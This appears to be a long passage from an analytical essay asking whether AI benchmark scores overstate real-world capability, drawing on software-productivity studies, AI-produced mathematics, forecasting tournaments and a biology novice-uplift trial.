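He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a public target in June 2025 for each engineer to use AI to double their number of accepted pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

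Only part of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

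The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study did not measure what the added code accomplished.

By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but its output had only doubled. Output would have risen tenfold if the developers had kept writing as many pull requests themselves as before, so much of the AI-authored code replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

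The company's spending on AI grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the increase in spending probably replaced spending on Cursor, a rival tool that the company was phasing out. Even so, anyone who judged AI's usefulness by Anthropic's sales to this company would have greatly overestimated its growth.

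The extra code also had to pass review. Pull requests more than tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

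The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. Studies disagree about whether AI-generated code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

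He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because few companies are as keen on AI or as generous with it. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts working on mature projects.

### Where the gain is lost between code and product

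In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

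| Stage of production | Output compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases, which people often compare, cover different tools. Agents that work on their own can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues measured no effect on releases for them. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases, though the gap is still very large.

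People may adopt new tools just when they have a lot to do, which could also produce a false effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software. Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 109%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a "weak-link" model. Each stage of production needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Somebody has to review the new code, test the product and decide to publish it, and extra code is of little use if nobody has time for this. How much gets through depends on how easily more code can make up for a lack of human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and rises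 as one can more easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. With human effort held constant, their fitted values imply that

growth at the next stage = (0.75*x*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the number of times the previous stage's output has grown, and 0.75 is the weight on that output. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3, for which the formula gives 1.5 times as many files. Applying it again to each later stage gives 1.3 times as many commits and finally 1.1 times as many releases. The observed figures were 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1. Even if AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, so that *x*⁻³ fell to zero, the next stage would grow only 1.6-fold.

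The match is close partly because Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete data, and they call the model highly stylised. Agents did better than the model predicts. They raised the numbers of files, commits and pull requests by far more than writing more code could alone, so they must also have done some of the later work. The gap between code and products may narrow as agents take over more stages.

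Little of the extra software has found users so far. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also increased sharply. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The new apps may be poor, or there may be more of them than people have time to try. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and the second explanation would apply even if AI wrote excellent software. They also didn't measure software that companies build for their own use, which is a large part of the industry.

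The loss between code and product is similarly ambiguous. People may do the later stages because AI can't, or because companies haven't yet let it try. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing and the share of changes that had to be undone didn't rise, so the second explanation looks at least partly right for review. Neither study tested whether AI could decide what to build, a skill closer to the research judgement that agents lacked in the NeurIPS experiment.

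Demirer and colleagues offer more direct evidence on whether better scores lead to better work. They tracked people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while they were using Opus 4 and 4.1, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, saw no such rise. This suggests that progress in the models carried over to real programming. A study by He and colleagues could not confirm this at their company. They found as large an effect for a made-up release date in August 2025 as for the real releases, so their method could not separate the effect of better models from general growth in use.

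### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives more direct evidence of ability, because a correct proof counts whether or not anyone adopts the system that wrote it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* points out that an open problem has no complete solution in the literature, so leaked answers are not a concern.

The first prominent claim was false. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, had missed.

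By May 2026, AI was solving problems that no one had solved before. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls results like this an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics.

Examples of success don't show how often AI succeeds, and companies have disclosed little about their failed attempts. Epoch AI therefore built a test from open problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Erdős had posed or studied, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath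 Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. The table includes the original two successes.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
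| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra solved two problems on every attempt, three on some attempts and the rest on none. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,400 in total, but the whole effort cost over $220,000 because nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve. Someone who saw only the successes would think AI was far cheaper and more reliable at research than it was.

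The test may also understate what models can do, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 previously unsolved problems by 29 October, about two months after the test began. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before then. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

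### How good are OpenAI's 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and organized into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI said the average result needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

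Most of the results still lack a computer-checked proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Those 17 are just over 2% of the total, but the true error rate is probably higher because experts have not yet checked many of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

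Correct results may also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a proof in Lean.

Even when a proof is written in Lean, people still have to check that the code proves what the paper claims. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

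There is also a dispute over how much of the Navier–Stokes work the AI did by itself. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they were right, the solution would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, even if the proof is correct.

In late October, OpenAI released its model's work on two more long-standing problems, so experts can check it. OpenAI also said the model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. But the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't yet count the claim as evidence.

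The case for real mathematical ability does not depend on these disputed results, because Epoch AI checked Astra's solutions itself and a large share of the October results have machine-checked proofs. The success rate is much less certain. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model is good at most kinds of mathematics or only the kinds in the release.

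These results also don't explain why the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed. Those agents had to choose a promising approach to a loosely worded question, and no program could tell them whether their paper was any good, whereas a mathematical conjecture is precise and a proof is either valid or not. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the questions itself, because the questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed. That would be a step towards research judgement, but OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about it.

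### Fast methods and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread through society about as gradually. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, explains that they divide this process into three stages: invention, such as a better language model; innovation, such as a legal research tool that uses the model; and diffusion, such as the tool's spread through law firms. They think most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan described a large gap between models and products, and said that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

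Other people treat revenue as evidence of capability. Erdil proposes it as a better guide than benchmarks, and the AI Futures Project has added it to its forecasting method. The argument is that customers who keep paying have tried AI on their own work and found it worth the money. Developers also can't train a model for the private needs of thousands of firms the way they can for a public benchmark.

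The software studies mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The company with the 2025 target had unlimited access to AI and still needed ten months to double its pull requests. Developers gained little at first and little in old code, and much of the extra work was delayed in review. Sales are hard to defend as a measure of capability, because the same company's spending on Claude Code rose twentyfold while its output rose less than twofold. OpenAI's mathematical model is another problem for that measure, since it has produced some of the strongest evidence of ability so far but is not for sale.

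The speed of change fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. Within roughly a year, the same company went from labelling hardly any pull requests as AI-authored to labelling about 90% of them, and it rebuilt its review process. The AI companies' 4.8-fold rise in revenue during 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a product that is spreading slowly, even if some of the spending is based on hope. And producing a mathematical proof with a model doesn't require an industry to reorganise, although Buzzard expects mathematicians to take time to accept the new proofs.

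Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI diffuses slowly doesn't justify a low estimate of its capability, because capability could still advance far ahead of its effects. According to Prospect, the argument holds even if language models keep improving quickly. It therefore supports forecasters who expected AI to change the economy slowly, but not those who expected it to remain bad at mathematics.

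## Did forecasters also underestimate what happened outside the tests?

Forecasts of outcomes outside the tests are the most direct way to check the objection that scores overstate capability. If forecasters underestimated the scores but understood what AI could do, they should have predicted revenue, usefulness and harm well, or even expected too much. Forecasts from before 2023 partly fit this pattern, and so do forecasts of a laboratory trial in biology. Forecasts for 2025 mostly don't, because forecasters came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

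### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2019, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run an AI forecasting tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto used them to look for a consistent bias. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers on particular AI topics, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

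For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the crowd's final distribution at which the result fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the crowd was unbiased, but would bunch near 100 if it had expected too little progress. Across all 69 questions, they did not differ significantly from an even spread (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test).

The forecasts were balanced overall because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though that could be due to chance. In a regression, the benchmark questions differed significantly from each of the other groups (p < 0.01), although a second check found a small overlap between benchmarks and economics.

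These results seem to fit the objection, since scores exceeded the forecasts and everything else fell short of them, but Prieto doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all. Some concerned the TOP500, a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines have no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers rely on. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the period when large numbers of people began to use language models.

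The computing questions may even count against the forecasters. Developers need computing power to train models, so forecasters who overestimate it should, other things being equal, overestimate scores too. To the extent that the questions concerned AI chips, forecasters who overestimated computing power but underestimated scores must have expected developers to get much less out of a given amount of computing than developers actually did.

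Only the economic questions came close to measuring AI's effect on the world, and Prieto found no clear bias in the forecasts on those questions. But a technology company's market value also depends on interest rates and on how investors feel about the rest of its business.

The crowd was not very accurate on any of these questions. Metaculus gives a score of zero to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities, and about three in ten forecasts scored worse than the even spread. Prieto saw no near misses among the largest errors, so they can't be blamed on bad luck with a deadline, as the error in the 2021 MATH forecast partly could. The forecasts that were too optimistic also tended to be far too optimistic. He said nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

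An earlier Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, whose forecasters included AI safety experts and some of the site's best users, showed no bias on its 34 resolved questions. That was too few to compare the benchmark questions with the others.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest's survey about 2025 asked the same people about both benchmark scores and events outside the tests. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period, so some respondents had seen a large jump in scores and others had not.

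Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results. Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the result.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
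| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Revenue surprised people most. Only 64 of the 111 intervals for it contained the result, when about 89 should have. But everyone was forecasting the same result for each event, so the column shows how much each event surprised the group and can't show whether its members are well calibrated in general. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing it, so the 85.8% may refer to the lower figure.

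The respondents were mostly people who already expected a lot from AI. The AI Digest recruited them through X and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their good benchmark forecasts therefore don't show that the superforecasters who had been wrong about MATH had learned from their mistake. Their low revenue forecast is also more surprising because they were inclined to guess high.

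Some of the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks was luck. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The two groups' combined forecast was almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, which would make the RE-Bench forecast an underestimate. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July, so the year's first and last scores come from partly different tests.

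Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which OpenAI treats as one category. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that forecast could be checked.

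The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The three median forecasts score 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. But three questions are too few to judge a group of forecasters, and the outcomes were a company's decisions about its own products. In the last category, many respondents had doubted that AI would help non-experts much with dangerous biology, and Epoch AI counts them as wrong because OpenAI decided that it would.

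Forecasters overestimated public concern, predicting about three times the actual share. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters picked a small round number. This error has little to do with whether benchmark scores mislead, because the public could ignore a very capable technology or worry about a useless one.

### Where the revenue error came from

About half of the error on revenue came from the survey itself. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives almost $22 billion. Actual revenue was 1.4 times that amount, compared with 1.9 times the original forecast. Epoch AI's adjusted forecast is lower, at most $19.2 billion,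 because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple.

Confusing annualised revenue with the year's total sales could also have lowered the forecast. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company the December figure is much larger than the whole year's sales. But of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and only two clearly meant the year's total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell.

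Cotra took part in the survey and came third. In her review for Planned Obsolescence, she says that she misread the question and that total sales for the year came very close to her forecast of $17 billion. But she doesn't accept this as an excuse, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure, which was annualised, by the growth she expected, and would have given the same number anyway. She thinks that with the correct starting figure her forecast would have been only somewhat too low.

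With the base corrected, the companies' revenue still grew 4.8-fold, compared with the 3.4-fold growth the typical respondent expected. But spending on AI can grow much faster than the work it produces, as it did at the software company that set out to double its output. The revenue error is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's commercial impact, but weaker evidence that they underestimated its capability. It also counts against the idea that people who follow AI closely always overestimate its real-world effects.

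### Forecasters who marked their own work

Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 show the opposite of the pattern the objection predicts. She entered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before o3 was announced. She expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score twelvefold. She greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that people usually make the reverse mistake, and thought she had made it herself in earlier years, though she had written nothing down that could confirm this.

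Another forecaster, who wrote a private list of AI predictions in January 2024, did find the usual pattern, in which benchmarks and capabilities improved quickly while effects on the world, especially public backlash, came more slowly than expected. Of the 16 predictions for that year, the forecaster later marked seven correct, six incorrect and three unclear. Two of the incorrect predictions were about protests by artists and musicians, which never reached the expected size. Another was that Microsoft's Copilot and similar tools would make office workers 25% faster at short tasks.

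Most of that evidence concerns how people react to AI. The prediction about office work is more relevant, but the forecaster marked it wrong without citing a measurement. The forecaster was correctly pessimistic about one capability, predicting that AI assistants would still be unable to use a web browser for more than 30 seconds without supervision. The forecaster apparently judged this ability well but expected too much social change.

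The most detailed self-assessment is AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which covers *AI 2027*, the scenario Lifland co-wrote. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The average across the categories was about 0.65.

| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
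| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points from 72%, but they rose 2.5 points. Like Cotra, it overestimated benchmark progress and slightly underestimated revenue.

The 0.65 figure depends heavily on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so giving every prediction equal weight, instead of every category, raises the average to 0.75 and the median to 0.84. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon is either 1.04 or 0.66, depending on which version of the group's graph one uses, because the original contained an error. The speed at which AI accelerates research came out behind schedule mainly because the group later lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at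 the start.

By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The new calculation left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and some older predictions about computing, so the increase doesn't show that the world was catching up with the scenario. The group's largest error was now in its prediction about public concern. AI seemed much more prominent to the group than it had a year before, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change.

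A group that grades its own predictions can be unintentionally generous, especially with verbal ones. In its scenario, for example, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, and it judged this broadly accurate. Most readers would agree, though few could say what result would have made the prediction false. Numerical predictions are harder to grade generously, and the group had no reason to invent the failures it reported among them.

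### Early results for 2026

The group's overestimates did not last. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI's progress at programming on its own had been faster than expected over the previous three to five months, and that programming agents had become enormously more useful and popular. In this period, forecasters underestimated AI both on a test and in the corresponding practical work.

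The successor to the 2025 survey closed on 25 January 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it asks where benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and the amount AI speeds up people's work will stand at the end of the year. Three of the organisers' staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the previous round, although each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress.

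Cotra's own list for 2026 allows an earlier check. Besides forecasting numbers, she chose two practical tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her view of all ten tasks as of 13 August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
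|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Finish a Pokémon game like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: not done |
| Game design | Make a passable interactive story: probably done | Make a very good one: not done |
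| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguable |

She judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone supports this less than her wording suggests. Her probabilities imply that AI would reach five of the ten milestones by the end of December. About 60% of the time had passed, so if successes arrived at an even rate, she should have expected three by then. AI had clearly reached two, and whether it had reached two more depends on how one reads the criteria.

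The differences between areas are more informative. AI was well ahead of Cotra's forecast in mathematics but roughly on track in logistics. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with caterers and guests who change their minds, and she thinks poor reliability and judgement would hurt AI badly there. She also doubts that companies are just slow to offer AI wedding planning, because people would pay for it and she would have heard of it. Her list probably overstates AI's overall ability, since she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks are also easier for AI. She relied a good deal on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to help her mark the results.

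### Impressive and useful

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that models keep getting "more impressive at the rate the short timelines people predict" and "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Many people now repeat this description of the supposed pattern. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years, and people with long timelines expect it to take decades.

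The 2025 survey is a reasonable test of the remark because it recorded people's timelines as well as their benchmark forecasts. If the remark were right about impressiveness, people with short timelines should have forecast the benchmarks better. They forecast higher scores but were no more accurate than people with longer timelines. The AI Futures Project and Cotra also expected scores to rise faster than they did. On this evidence, AI became impressive slightly more slowly in 2025 than its most enthusiastic followers had predicted, except at cybersecurity.

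Epoch AI says that its results largely support Patel, but it also points out that revenue grew faster than people with either outlook predicted. If revenue measures usefulness, that counts against the part of Patel's view about usefulness. It is hard to see what other results support that part, because the remaining questions outside the benchmarks concerned public opinion and OpenAI's risk ratings, and neither shows how useful the models were.

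Patel's view has better support if usefulness means how much people produce with AI. For instance, Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised the amount of code far more than the number of published products. But nobody seems to have asked people with long and short timelines to forecast those quantities, so this evidence can show that usefulness lags behind impressiveness, but not which group predicted it better.

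In the same survey, people who gave later dates for machines that outdo people at every cognitive task forecast the benchmarks just as well as the others. The crowd was about right on benchmarks, and its median date for such machines was 2030, but the AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer that the world is on course for 2030. The survey gives a good reason to agree, since the same reasoning would also put the world on course for the later dates.

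Patel also disputes the usual explanation for AI's limited use, that companies are slow to adopt any new technology. Companies hire people constantly, he argues, and a capable new employee becomes useful quickly. An AI that could do the same work would spread even faster, since it could read all of a firm's files within minutes and the firm could copy it once it had proved itself. He infers that today's models lack an ability that most jobs require, which he thinks is learning on the job. One of his examples is a biologist who recently had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of cell. Developers could easily train a model to do that, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have a different small task tomorrow.

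If Patel is right, slow adoption is evidence of low capability. Forecasters who expected AI to have little effect would then have been right about both what it could do and what companies would do with it. Patel's claim goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which allows AI to be capable of far more than it is used for.

His argument works best for an AI that could replace a whole employee. If a system does only half of someone's job, even very well, the company has to separate the two halves, find somebody to check the work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. None of this is necessary when it hires a person. Such a system could therefore spread slowly despite being very capable.

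To support his view, Patel compares AI companies' revenue with the wages of the world's knowledge workers, which he puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year. He says the revenue is four orders of magnitude smaller, or about one ten-thousandth of those wages. Annualised revenue was $30.4 billion by the end of that month, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. That is still a huge gap, but at 2025's growth rate, revenue would grow tenfold in less than a year and a half. Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was already $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

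### A written test and a laboratory trial in biology

Biology offers a rare case in which people made forecasts, researchers gave AI a written test, and a trial then measured what novices could do with AI's help. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

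AI already had much of that ability. The test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when compared with each on the same questions. A top team would presumably do better than most individuals, so these figures don't by themselves show that o3 had met the forecast's condition. Epoch AI, apparently referring to the same study, writes that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help.

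A written test shows how well a model answers an expert's questions, but not whether a beginner would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or have the manual skill to act on a right one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. A random half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with nobody to guide them. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

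Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the median forecasts with the actual results.

| Share of novices who completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
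| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

Forecasters here expected too much of AI outside the test, as the objection predicts. The second survey took place after the trial had begun, when some respondents may have known how well o3 had done on the written test. If so, they probably overestimated how strongly the score indicated practical help. The two surveys may not have involved the same people, so they can't show that any one forecaster both underestimated AI on the test and overestimated it outside the test.

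Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The groups rank differently on how much they expected AI to help. The virologists badly overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, with or without AI, but their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. These ratios are crude, since each divides one median by another and may not reflect what any single forecaster believed.

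### What an inconclusive trial leaves open

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a large effect from AI. Only nine people completed the core sequence, five without AI and four with it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would usually miss a doubling from 6.6% and could reliably detect only a tripling, to about 20%.

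The trial provides much stronger evidence about the absolute rates. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI is probably between 1% and 13%. That rules out the median forecast of 27% and makes the superforecasters' 16% very unlikely. The forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they could still have been right that AI would double a low success rate.

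Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this analysis after the results were in, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure.

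Other results point towards a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On one task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. A novice who gets further before failing might finish with a few more weeks, so the trial could understate how much AI would help someone willing to spend longer.

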